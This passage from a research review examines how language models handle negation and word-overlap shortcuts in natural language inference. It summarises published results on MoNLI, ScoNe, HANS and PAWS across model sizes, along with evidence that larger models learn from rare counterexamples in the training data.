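Few studies give enough detail to show whether larger models do better on the negation test in particular. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared base and large versions of three models, but combined the negation test with the tests for word overlap, length and spelling errors. The last column gives the error on these tests divided by the error on ordinary MultiNLI examples.

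| Model | MultiNLI (%) | Four stress tests combined (%) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.5 | 63.5 | 2.2 |
| BERT-large | 85.7 | 67.3 | 2.3 |
| XLNet-base | 86.6 | 68.5 | 2.4 |
| XLNet-large | 89.3 | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 66.4 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9 | 73.4 | 2.6 |

The large versions score four to seven points higher on the stress tests, but their errors there shrink only about as fast as they do elsewhere. The rare MultiNLI groups showed the same pattern across sizes of BERT.

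Training data also matters. *Adversarial NLI* reports that BERT, after training on four NLI datasets, scored 64.9 percent with the negated clause and 61.6 percent with the control. XLNet with the same training scored 59.9 and 68.7 percent. BERT therefore did better than XLNet on the negation test, although it was weaker on MultiNLI, and the negated clause lowered BERT's accuracy less than the control did.

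Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Among the models with at least 85 percent accuracy on ordinary examples, the best score on each part of the stress-test collection was between 76.8 and 90.6 percent. If that range covers the negation test, at least one model beat the large encoders of 2020 by at least 16 points. Gupta and colleagues still conclude that scaling alone doesn't make models robust enough. Later researchers also gave the test to GPT-4 and Llama 2, but prompted the models instead of fine-tuning them.

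### When "not" reverses the answer

A test for the second error needs pairs whose label depends on negation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 such pairs. They made each pair by taking a sentence from SNLI and replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but not the reverse. With "not" in both sentences, the direction of entailment flips, because children who aren't holding plants can't be holding flowers. In 1,202 of the pairs, "not" applies to the replaced word.

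They trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI:

| Model | SNLI (%) | MoNLI without negation (%) | MoNLI with negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 |
| Simple recurrent network | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| ESIM (a recurrent network with attention) | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

BERT is the most accurate at identifying how the nouns relate, but it gets nearly every negated pair wrong. A model that ignores "not" answers a negated pair incorrectly whenever it identifies the relation correctly, so greater accuracy on the nouns lowers its score. This makes it hard to use the test to compare models of different sizes, because a larger model could score lower without handling negation any worse.

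SNLI provides little training signal for the reversal, since only 38 of its examples have negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data changed almost nothing, perhaps because few of them depend on this kind of reasoning.

After some further training on negated MoNLI pairs, BERT-base labelled 90.0 percent of new ones correctly, even though none of the swapped words had appeared in the negated training pairs, and it kept its accuracy on SNLI. When trained on those pairs alone, the pretrained BERT reached 96.7 percent, while a BERT with random starting weights reached only 62.3 percent. BERT had apparently learned how the nouns relate during pretraining but still needed to learn to reverse that relation under negation.

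### Negation that counts and negation that doesn't

The 2.2 percent could also be the result of answering "contradiction" to nearly every negated pair, since MoNLI's only labels are entailment and neutral. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) helps to tell the two explanations apart. It expands each negated MoNLI pair into six pairs, with zero, one or two negations. Some negations have the swapped word in their scope, the part of the sentence that they deny, and some don't. "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" entails that he did not fall off a racehorse. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the "not" doesn't apply to the fall. Two negations that both apply to the fall cancel out.

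She et al. tested DeBERTa-v3-base after fine-tuning it on general NLI data, and again after adding MoNLI. They also prompted InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) in 12 ways. The best prompt gave solved examples and asked for reasoning before the answer.

| Negations in each sentence | A model that ignores negation (%) | DeBERTa, general data (%) | DeBERTa, with MoNLI (%) | InstructGPT, best prompt (%) |
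|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 |
| one, out of scope | 100 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 |
| two, out of scope | 100 | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| two, both in scope | 100 | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 |
| one, in scope | 0 | 5.0 | 100 | 69 |
| one in scope, one out | 0 | 5.0 | 100 | 43 |

On ScoNe, DeBERTa with general training behaves much like a model that ignores negation. It can't be answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, or it would also fail where the negation is irrelevant. But ScoNe puts negation in the premise as well as the hypothesis, so the cue may still affect DeBERTa when only the hypothesis is negated. DeBERTa-base does make more errors than usual in MultiNLI's groups with misleading negation. DeBERTa may well ignore negation in some kinds of examples and treat it as a sign of contradiction in others.

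With MoNLI added to its training data, DeBERTa learned to reverse its answer for a negation in scope, but it also reversed it for double negations, and its accuracy on them fell from 91.0 to 8.9 percent. Training on ScoNe itself brought accuracy to 100 percent in every condition.

InstructGPT was 82 percent accurate overall, but a model that ignored every negation would still score about 66 percent. On the two conditions where negation changes the answer, InstructGPT scored 69 and 43 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that ignored every negation would score zero on both, so InstructGPT must have responded to "not" some of the time.

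The format of the task was part of the difficulty. She et al. also wrote 74 sets of unfinished stories in which the right ending depends on a negation, such as one about a pupil who does or doesn't like maths and has to take calculus. InstructGPT wrote a fitting ending for 92 percent of the stories without examples in the prompt and 95 percent with them.

### Base and large encoders on negated pairs

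The MoNLI and ScoNe studies did not compare several sizes of one model, but another set of pairs allows that comparison. Hossain and colleagues (2020) took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE, added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and had people label the new pairs. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, tested base and large encoders on these pairs.

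They also tried improving the encoders with extra pretraining before fine-tuning. A program added or removed a negation in sentences from Wikipedia, and the encoder learned to tell the sentence that really came next in an article from the altered one. The table gives each accuracy first without and then with this pretraining.

| Model | SNLI, negated (%) | MultiNLI, negated (%) | RTE, negated (%) |
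|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 44.8 / 47.4 | 63.5 / 65.0 | 52.7 / 74.5 |
| BERT-large | 50.0 / 52.7 | 67.5 / 67.7 | 53.4 / 78.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 55.2 / 54.6 | 67.1 / 66.5 | 58.7 / 78.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.0 / 56.5 | 69.9 / 69.9 | 84.7 / 87.2 |

The large versions do better throughout, but on SNLI and MultiNLI they gain only one to five points, and all the models stay far below their ordinary accuracy of 84 to 93 percent. On these two datasets, moving to the large version helps BERT-base more than the extra pretraining does. On RTE, the extra pretraining adds about 20 points or more to every model except RoBERTa-large, which already did well.

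Ordinary test examples would not have shown the problem. On the MultiNLI development examples that contain negation, BERT-base scored 84.3 percent, almost the same as its overall 84.5. A model can label most of these examples correctly without working out what the negation does.

Accuracy on the negated pairs still mixes the two errors. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) examined RoBERTa's mistakes on a harder set, in which the negation applies to only part of a clause. Most of these mistakes came from answering "entailment" too often, the opposite of what relying on the negation cue would produce.

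*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) measured the second error in pretrained models without NLI training. It tests whether adding a negation to one of two sentences changes the word that a model puts in a gap, and compares this with the effect of a control change that involves no negation. BERT-base's predictions hardly changed with the negation. BERT-large's changed more, but they also changed too much with the control. RoBERTa-large had the clearest result. Its predictions dropped by more than 50 percent for a negation in either sentence and only slightly for the controls. The larger model did better in both families, though the paper tested only two sizes of each.

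### Negated questions and the cost of knowing more

The trend is less encouraging for questions that rely on a model's memory. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on negated instructions and found that larger models were less accurate. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on negated multiple-choice questions could fall and then rise as models grew.

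Both patterns can arise from two abilities that improve at different rates. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and adding "not" swaps which is right. Let *q* be the chance that a model knows the answer to the plain question, and *n* the chance that it takes account of "not". If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated question is:

accuracy = q · n + (1 − q) · (1 − n)

The second term covers the cases where two mistakes cancel out. With invented values for three models:

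| Model | Knows the plain answer (*q*) | Takes account of "not" (*n*) | Accuracy on the negated question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.60 | 0.10 | 42 |
| medium | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18 |
| large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86 |

The medium model scores lower than the small one because it has learned more of the answers that "not" makes wrong, rather than because it is worse at negation. Zhang and colleagues explain their curve in a similar way.

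The encoders tested by Rezaei and Blanco show a small version of this effect. BERT completes "A beagle is a type of" with "dog", and it often does the same after "A beagle is not a type of". Rezaei and Blanco counted how often models repeated the original answer in negated statements from four collections of facts. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did so more often than the base versions in seven of eight comparisons. On one collection, RoBERTa's error rate was 11.4 percent for the base version and 14.3 percent for the large version. The large version also completed more of the plain statements correctly, 15.5 percent against 11.9.

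A weak model can appear to handle negation because its wrong answers can become correct when the statement is negated. *Life after BERT* (2022) found that one version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scored 27.8 percent on simple negated statements. Much of that score was luck. For example, the model completed both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a" with "vegetable".

When a passage supplies the answer, knowledge from pretraining interferes less, and larger models do better. CondaQA contains 14,182 questions about passages that contain negation. Each passage also comes in edited versions that reword the negation, change its scope or remove it. Rezaei and Blanco list results for UnifiedQA, a family of models already trained on about a million question-answer pairs. Accuracy rose from 58.0 percent at 220 million parameters to 66.7 percent at 770 million and 73.3 percent at 3 billion.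 Across the same three sizes, the share of questions that a model answered correctly for all versions of a passage rose from 17.5 to 30.2 to 42.2 percent.

The UnifiedQA figures come from an earlier study, in which RoBERTa-large scored 54.1 percent. In Rezaei and Blanco's own run, the same model scored 64.9 percent. Differences in training can therefore matter as much as a threefold increase in size, at least on this dataset.

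These question-answering results do not measure the negation cue from NLI, which leads models to give "not" too much weight. A model that answers "dog" after "not a type of" has given the word too little weight. The fall in accuracy on negated questions is therefore not evidence that larger models rely more on the link between "not" and contradiction.

### How models process negation internally

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of six open-weight decoders, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, such as "frog" and "mammal".

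The models preferred the right word for 92 to 97 percent of the plain prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the negation had at least moved the scores in the right direction:

Δ(prompt) = score of "mammal" − score of "frog"

sensitivity = share of pairs in which Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(plain prompt)

If "frog" leads by four points after the plain prompt and by one after the negated prompt, the model gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair still counts as sensitive. Sensitivity was between 95 and 98 percent in all six models. The test is easy to pass because any shift in the right direction counts, but the result rules out the possibility that "not" has no effect on the models' predictions.

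To find out why the shift was often too small, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions in the text. From a chosen layer onward, they let each position draw only on itself and an empty start symbol. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model, for example from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral. Evidently, some of the attention in the later layers had been promoting "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", and had overridden a better answer formed earlier. The improved figures are for whichever layer worked best on the same prompts, so they may be somewhat too high. They are still far below the models' accuracy on plain prompts.

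Further experiments on Llama and Mistral traced how the better answer arises. Early layers carry information about "not" to the word it applies to. Attention in the middle layers then passes on a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes words such as "solid". Zhou and colleagues found that, for more than 80 percent of the examples in Llama, the words the middle layers promoted most included some related to the negated idea. Less often, these layers also lowered the scores of words related to the original idea.

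So the same model can contain both a process that uses negation and one that overrides it, and its answer depends on which has more influence. Similarly, Izmailov and colleagues got better answers from features BERT already had by retraining its last layer on balanced data. If a larger model does better on a negation test, its processing of negation may have improved or the associations that override it may have weakened, and accuracy alone can't show which.

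Zhou and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through pretraining but didn't compare sizes within a family. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off, much as Zhang and colleagues saw with increasing size. The model seems to have learned associations between words before it could reliably override them. The six models date from 2023 to 2025, so their accuracy on these prompts is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

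## Word-overlap tests and the role of rare counterexamples

When every word of a MultiNLI hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. Models trained on MultiNLI can learn to answer "entailment" whenever overlap is complete. Overlap isn't a hypothesis-only cue, but this shortcut matters here because researchers have tested it in models from 4 million to 30 billion parameters, and it is the only shortcut with a well-tested explanation of why larger models rely on it less.

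### HANS and its three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS from 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs. It targets three related shortcuts, each of which gives the wrong answer "entailment" for the pair in its row:

| Shortcut | The premise is taken to entail | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | anything built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" | "The doctor paid the actor" |
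| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" | "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" | "The artist slept" |

Each shortcut has 10,000 pairs, half of them entailed. A model that always follows the shortcut gets only the entailed pairs right, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailed", because the difference between them is often unclear in these sentences. McCoy and colleagues also chose nouns and verbs that combine freely. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" is as plausible as "The actor paid the doctor", so the hypothesis alone reveals little about the label.

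BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, labelled nearly all the entailed pairs in HANS correctly. On the pairs that were not entailed, its accuracy averaged about 16 percent for lexical overlap, 4 percent for subsequences and 16 percent for constituents. It labelled every pair that swapped subject and object as entailed, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they don't make the same mistakes. Crowd workers who had passed simple control questions scored 75 percent on entailed pairs and 77 percent on the others, and three linguists averaged 97 percent overall.

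MultiNLI has few training examples that would discourage a model from using the lexical overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 may be less effective than they seem, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by learning that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

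### Accuracy by model size

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten encoders on MultiNLI and tested them on all of HANS. They did this twice, once with a widely used training program and once with one they wrote. The MultiNLI scores below come from the widely used program.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI (%) | HANS, standard program (%) | HANS, own program (%) |
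|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
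| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

Accuracy on MultiNLI rises by 15 points from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, while accuracy on HANS stays near chance. HANS accuracy begins to improve with BERT-base, or with BERT-large according to the standard program's results.

Parameter count can't be the whole explanation. ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini and a tenth as many as BERT-base, yet it beats BERT-base by 13 points with the standard program and equals it with the other. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it processes a sentence in as many steps as BERT-base does. Depth and width may matter more than the number of separate parameters. Pretraining matters too, since RoBERTa-base does about as well as BERT-large with little more than a third of the parameters.

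### A reliance score that guessing can improve

The shortcut works on half of the pairs in HANS, so overall accuracy doesn't directly show how much a model uses it. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, therefore measured reliance as accuracy on pairs where the shortcut works minus accuracy on pairs where it fails. They used the lexical overlap part of HANS and compared models after one and six passes over MultiNLI, taking the median of six runs. The mean accuracies below are calculated from their figures for the two halves.

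| Model | Reliance, one pass | Mean accuracy, one pass (%) | Reliance, six passes | Mean accuracy, six passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.7 | 50.1 | 94.9 | 50.2 |
| BERT-mini | 91.3 | 49.5 | 28.4 | 49.5 |
| BERT-medium | 71.2 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 52.3 |
| BERT-base | 93.7 | 50.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 63.5 | 59.4 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.7 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 18.4 | 90.6 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

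Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training both reduce reliance on overlap. For BERT-base, longer training cuts the reliance score from 93.7 to 18.5 but raises mean accuracy only from about 50 to 53 percent.

The reason is easiest to see with two quantities. Let *a* be the share of entailed pairs that a model labels "entailment", and *b* the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels "entailment". Then:

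reliance = a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

mean accuracy = [a + (1 − b)] / 2 = (1 + a − b) / 2

The reliance score depends on the sum of *a* and *b*, which measures how often the model answers "entailment", while accuracy depends on their difference, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds of pair apart. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would therefore have a reliance score of zero, the best possible. After one pass, BERT-base answered "entailment" for 97.3 percent of the entailed pairs and 96.4 percent of the others. After six, the figures were 62.0 and 56.5 percent. It had stopped following the shortcut but could still barely tell the two kinds of pair apart.

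Larger models still do better when judged by accuracy. BERT-large reaches 75.3 percent after six passes and RoBERTa-large 96.0, and neither could do that just by answering "entailment" less often. The three smallest BERTs show no clear improvement in accuracy, even though BERT-mini's reliance score falls by 63 points.

A good score on HANS also doesn't mean that the tendency is gone. Bhargava and colleagues took MultiNLI training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30 percent of the content words. Accuracy on entailed examples rose by 18 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell by 29 and 8, even though the insertions reduced the overlap between the sentences and so might have been expected to produce fewer "entailment" answers. The models seem to lean towards "entailment" when their confidence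 is low.

### Decoders with billions of parameters

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, made the only comparison that includes models much larger than RoBERTa-large. They fine-tuned seven sizes of OPT, a family of decoders pretrained on the same text, but on only 16 examples in the main experiments and never more than 128. They left out the neutral examples, so guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy on both datasets.

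The figures below are averages over ten random draws of 16 MultiNLI examples. They are approximate because they were calculated from published differences. The HANS columns cover only the lexical overlap pairs. Each training run saves several versions of the model, and the result depends on which one researchers choose. The last column shows results for the version that does best on HANS itself, which makes them more flattering.

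| OPT size | MultiNLI (%) | HANS, version chosen on MultiNLI (%) | HANS, version chosen on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 60 | 50 | 51 |
| 350 million | 62 | 50 | 51 |
| 1.3 billion | 66 | 52 | 56 |
| 2.7 billion | 67 | 51 | 55 |
| 6.7 billion | 65 | 60 | 63 |
| 13 billion | 70 | 61 | 65 |
| 30 billion | 65 | 57 | 67 |

The OPT models' accuracy on HANS stayed at chance up to 2.7 billion parameters, then jumped by about nine points. The 30-billion model did worse than the 13-billion one unless its version was chosen by its HANS accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on RTE instead. Pythia, a second decoder family, gained about nine points on HANS between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. With more training examples, the smallest OPT models improved on the ordinary test but not on HANS, while the larger ones improved on both.

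These numbers can't be compared directly with those for BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained on nearly 393,000 examples. OPT needed billions of parameters to pass 60 percent because it had so few training examples, but the small training sets also gave it less chance to learn the shortcut. OPT-6.7B scores about 19 points lower than BERT-base on MultiNLI, yet its HANS score of 60 percent is higher than many published results for BERT-base.

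Decoders trained on a large amount of MultiNLI data still make these mistakes. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scores 91.7 percent on MultiNLI, which suggests it was trained on that dataset. On HANS, it labels 98.9 percent of the entailed pairs correctly but only 42.3 percent of the non-entailed pairs. Its average of 70.6 percent is below RoBERTa-large's, although Llama has more than 20 times as many parameters.

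Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, showed that more training can bring the shortcut back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiNLI, then trained it further on machine-written examples selected so that every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell towards zero. The selection was extreme, since only about 2 percent of MultiNLI's entailed pairs have full overlap, and machine-written data without it had no consistent effect. Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters did not retain what it had learned about word order once overlap alone predicted the training labels.

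### How larger models learn from rare exceptions

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretrained models learn from the few training examples where the shortcut fails, and that larger models do this better. They found evidence for this explanation of the gains rather than the simpler one, that larger models have learned more about language and so avoid the shortcut without help from the training data.

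By their count, MultiNLI contains 727 such counterexamples, or about one in 540 training examples. These are pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. The number depends on how one matches words. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, and Zhang and Pavlick counted 241.

To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples and retrained the models. They ranked all neutral and contradictory examples by word overlap, deleted increasing numbers from the top of the list, and compared this with deleting the same number at random. Random deletion didn't change accuracy on HANS, but deleting by overlap lowered it for every model. Once 6.4 percent had been deleted by overlap, most pretrained models were near chance and no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

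This is strong evidence that the models depend on such examples, but it doesn't show that the 727 alone account for the effect. If the 6.4 percent is a share of the whole training set, it comes to about 25,000 examples, most of which have high rather than full overlap. Deletion also both removes the examples from which a model could learn the exceptions and makes the shortcut more reliable in the remaining data. By McCoy and colleagues' count, 89 percent of full-overlap examples are entailed. Deleting the exceptions raises that to 100 percent, so a model can fit those examples with the shortcut alone. Deleting the same proportion of examples that support the shortcut would separate the two effects.

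The results for the separate parts of HANS also fit the explanation. McCoy and colleagues' counts for the three shortcuts overlap, but subtracting one from another gives the number of counterexamples of each type. The accuracies are Tu and colleagues':

| Part of HANS | Counterexamples of this type in MultiNLI | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 189 | 75.8 | 88.5 |
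| Constituent | 58 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| Subsequence | 14 | 52.7 | 63.9 |

Both models do best where MultiNLI has the most counterexamples and worst where it has the fewest. Three categories are too few to prove much, and the subsequence pairs may simply be harder, since some resemble sentences that people are known to misread.

Counterexamples also take longer to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, its accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap examples that aren't entailed took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Researchers normally stop training when ordinary accuracy stops improving, which here would be before BERT has learned the counterexamples. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that training BERT-base for more than ten passes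 significantly improves its HANS results.

### Results that don't fit so easily

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found much less benefit from longer training. Increasing training from three passes to 20 raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs only from 29.3 to 32.6 percent, and RoBERTa-base's stayed at 48.2. HANS scores vary so much between runs that the two sets of results may not conflict, but longer training clearly doesn't help reliably.

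They also questioned whether counterexamples are needed at all, using a method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021). The method trains a simple bag-of-words network on MultiNLI and lists the examples, about 63,000, that the network never learns or learns and then forgets. BERT-base, already fine-tuned on the full dataset, is then trained again on only those examples. This raised its HANS accuracy from 62.9 to 70.5 percent, while retraining on the same number of random examples gave 63.6 percent. The listed examples include an unusually large share of counterexamples, which seemed to explain the gain.

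But the gain hardly changed when Rajaee and colleagues removed the full-overlap counterexamples from the list, or when they removed all non-entailed examples with more than 80 percent overlap. They conclude that such examples are not the main reason the method works.

This doesn't refute Tu and colleagues, because BERT had already seen every counterexample in the first round, and the second round might only have had to make it use what it had learned. The list could also work without the extreme cases because it reverses a pattern in MultiNLI as a whole, where entailed pairs share more words than other pairs do. A second round of training on the list therefore weakens the link between overlap and entailment in general. An experiment that removed the counterexamples from both rounds would show whether BERT needs them.

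Rajaee and colleagues also found that the bias is narrower than the name "word overlap" suggests. They tested BERT-base on SNLI pairs sorted by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. With full overlap, it labelled 99.7 percent of the entailed pairs correctly but only 13.3 percent of the non-entailed pairs. With at least 80 percent but less than full overlap, the figures were 92.9 and 83.0 percent. One new word in the hypothesis is therefore often enough to prevent the error. With less than 20 percent overlap, the bias reverses and BERT favours non-entailment, labelling 55.5 percent of the entailed pairs and 96.7 percent of the non-entailed pairs correctly. HANS can't detect this second bias, because all its pairs have full overlap.

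### Paraphrases with the same words

If larger models are better at learning from counterexamples, they should also do better on other tasks whose training data contain a few. Tu and colleagues tested this on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has 364,000 question pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. In QQP, questions with the same words are nearly always paraphrases. The challenge set PAWS contains pairs that share the same words but often differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

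| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On PAWS, size and pretraining barely help. All five models score far below the 71.8 percent they would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Bandel and colleagues got slightly better results with ELECTRA, another encoder family. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, ELECTRA's accuracy rose from 10.6 percent for the small version to 35.1 for the base and 42.0 for the large. RoBERTa-large was only two points better than RoBERTa-base on these pairs.

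Tu and colleagues think that QQP, with about 250 counterexamples, has too few for a pattern as difficult as the one in PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy soon reached 100 percent on HANS but climbed slowly to about 90 percent on PAWS. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how hard the exception is to recognise.

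A second deletion experiment supports this account more cleanly than the one on MultiNLI. Training BERT-base on QQP together with three NLI datasets (MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS) raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1 to 45.9 percent. When Tu and colleagues removed the 228 QQP pairs that had full word overlap but were not paraphrases, accuracy fell to 38.2 percent, compared with 44.3 percent when they removed 228 random pairs. Fewer than one in a thousand training examples therefore accounted for most of the gain. The extra datasets had apparently helped BERT learn from the exceptions in QQP rather than supplying exceptions of their own. Removing MultiNLI's counterexamples did little more harm than removing random MultiNLI examples, and leaving out HANS lowered PAWS accuracy by only 0.6 points.

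The evidence that size helps is stronger for reading comprehension. Bandel and colleagues wrote 365 questions that each share most of their words with a passage, but about half can't be answered from it. ELECTRA-small recognised 32.6 percent of the unanswerable questions, ELECTRA-base 54.6 percent and ELECTRA-large 72.3 percent. All three were about 90 percent accurate on the answerable questions. Longer training made almost no difference here.

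### What larger models bring from pretraining

Tu and colleagues' experiments don't explain why larger models learn more from the same few exceptions. Bandel and colleagues suggest that the ability comes from pretraining, because larger models are better at modelling rare text. They collected 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and used three GPT-2 models to pick out the most and least probable fifths. They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa could restore hidden words in each group, using perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

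| Model | Perplexity, probable sentences | Perplexity, improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa have 4 and 8 percent lower perplexity than the base versions on probable sentences, and 15 and 33 percent lower perplexity on improbable ones. Bandel and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models have more capacity to learn unusual patterns, including the exceptions to a shortcut.

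The evidence is indirect. An improbable sentence in Wikipedia differs from a rare combination of overlap and label in MultiNLI, and no experiment has directly linked the two. Perplexity also can't go below 1, so it had little room to fall on the probable sentences. From BERT-tiny to BERT-mini, it fell by almost the same percentage on the probable and improbable sentences.

The OPT results suggest that pretraining does more than help models learn from counterexamples. Each OPT training set had 16 examples, eight of them contradictions. MultiNLI has about 131,000 contradictions, so even if all 727 counterexamples were among them, the chance that a training set included one would be less than 5 percent. The larger OPT models still did better on HANS than the smaller ones, so they must have learned about word order in pretraining and applied it after seeing a few ordinary examples.

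Rajaee and colleagues' tests of BERT before fine-tuning are consistent with this. When they turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task, BERT showed no preference for "entailment" on high-overlap pairs. A few training examples were enough to create the preference, and balancing overlap in those examples partly prevented it. BERT therefore learns the shortcut during fine-tuning. A larger model may start with more knowledge that competes with the shortcut, and may also learn more from exceptions to it.

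### Whether the explanation extends to negation

Exceptions to the negation cue are much more common than exceptions to word overlap. MultiNLI has nearly 7,000 when counted with the usual list of four negation words. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a list that includes "not", "don't" and "any", and found at least one of its words in 31.5 percent of contradictions and 10.4 percent of other examples. Those other examples are the exceptions, and there are about 27,000 of them, about 37 times the 727 for word overlap.

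If models learn to avoid shortcuts from exceptions, they should start to avoid the negation shortcut at a smaller size than the overlap shortcut, and they do. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, worst-group accuracy on misleading negation rose from 19 to 55 percent, while accuracy on HANS stayed near 50. However, exceptions may not be the only reason for the difference, because the rare MultiNLI groups are ordinary pairs much like the training data, whereas HANS sentences are unlike anything in MultiNLI.

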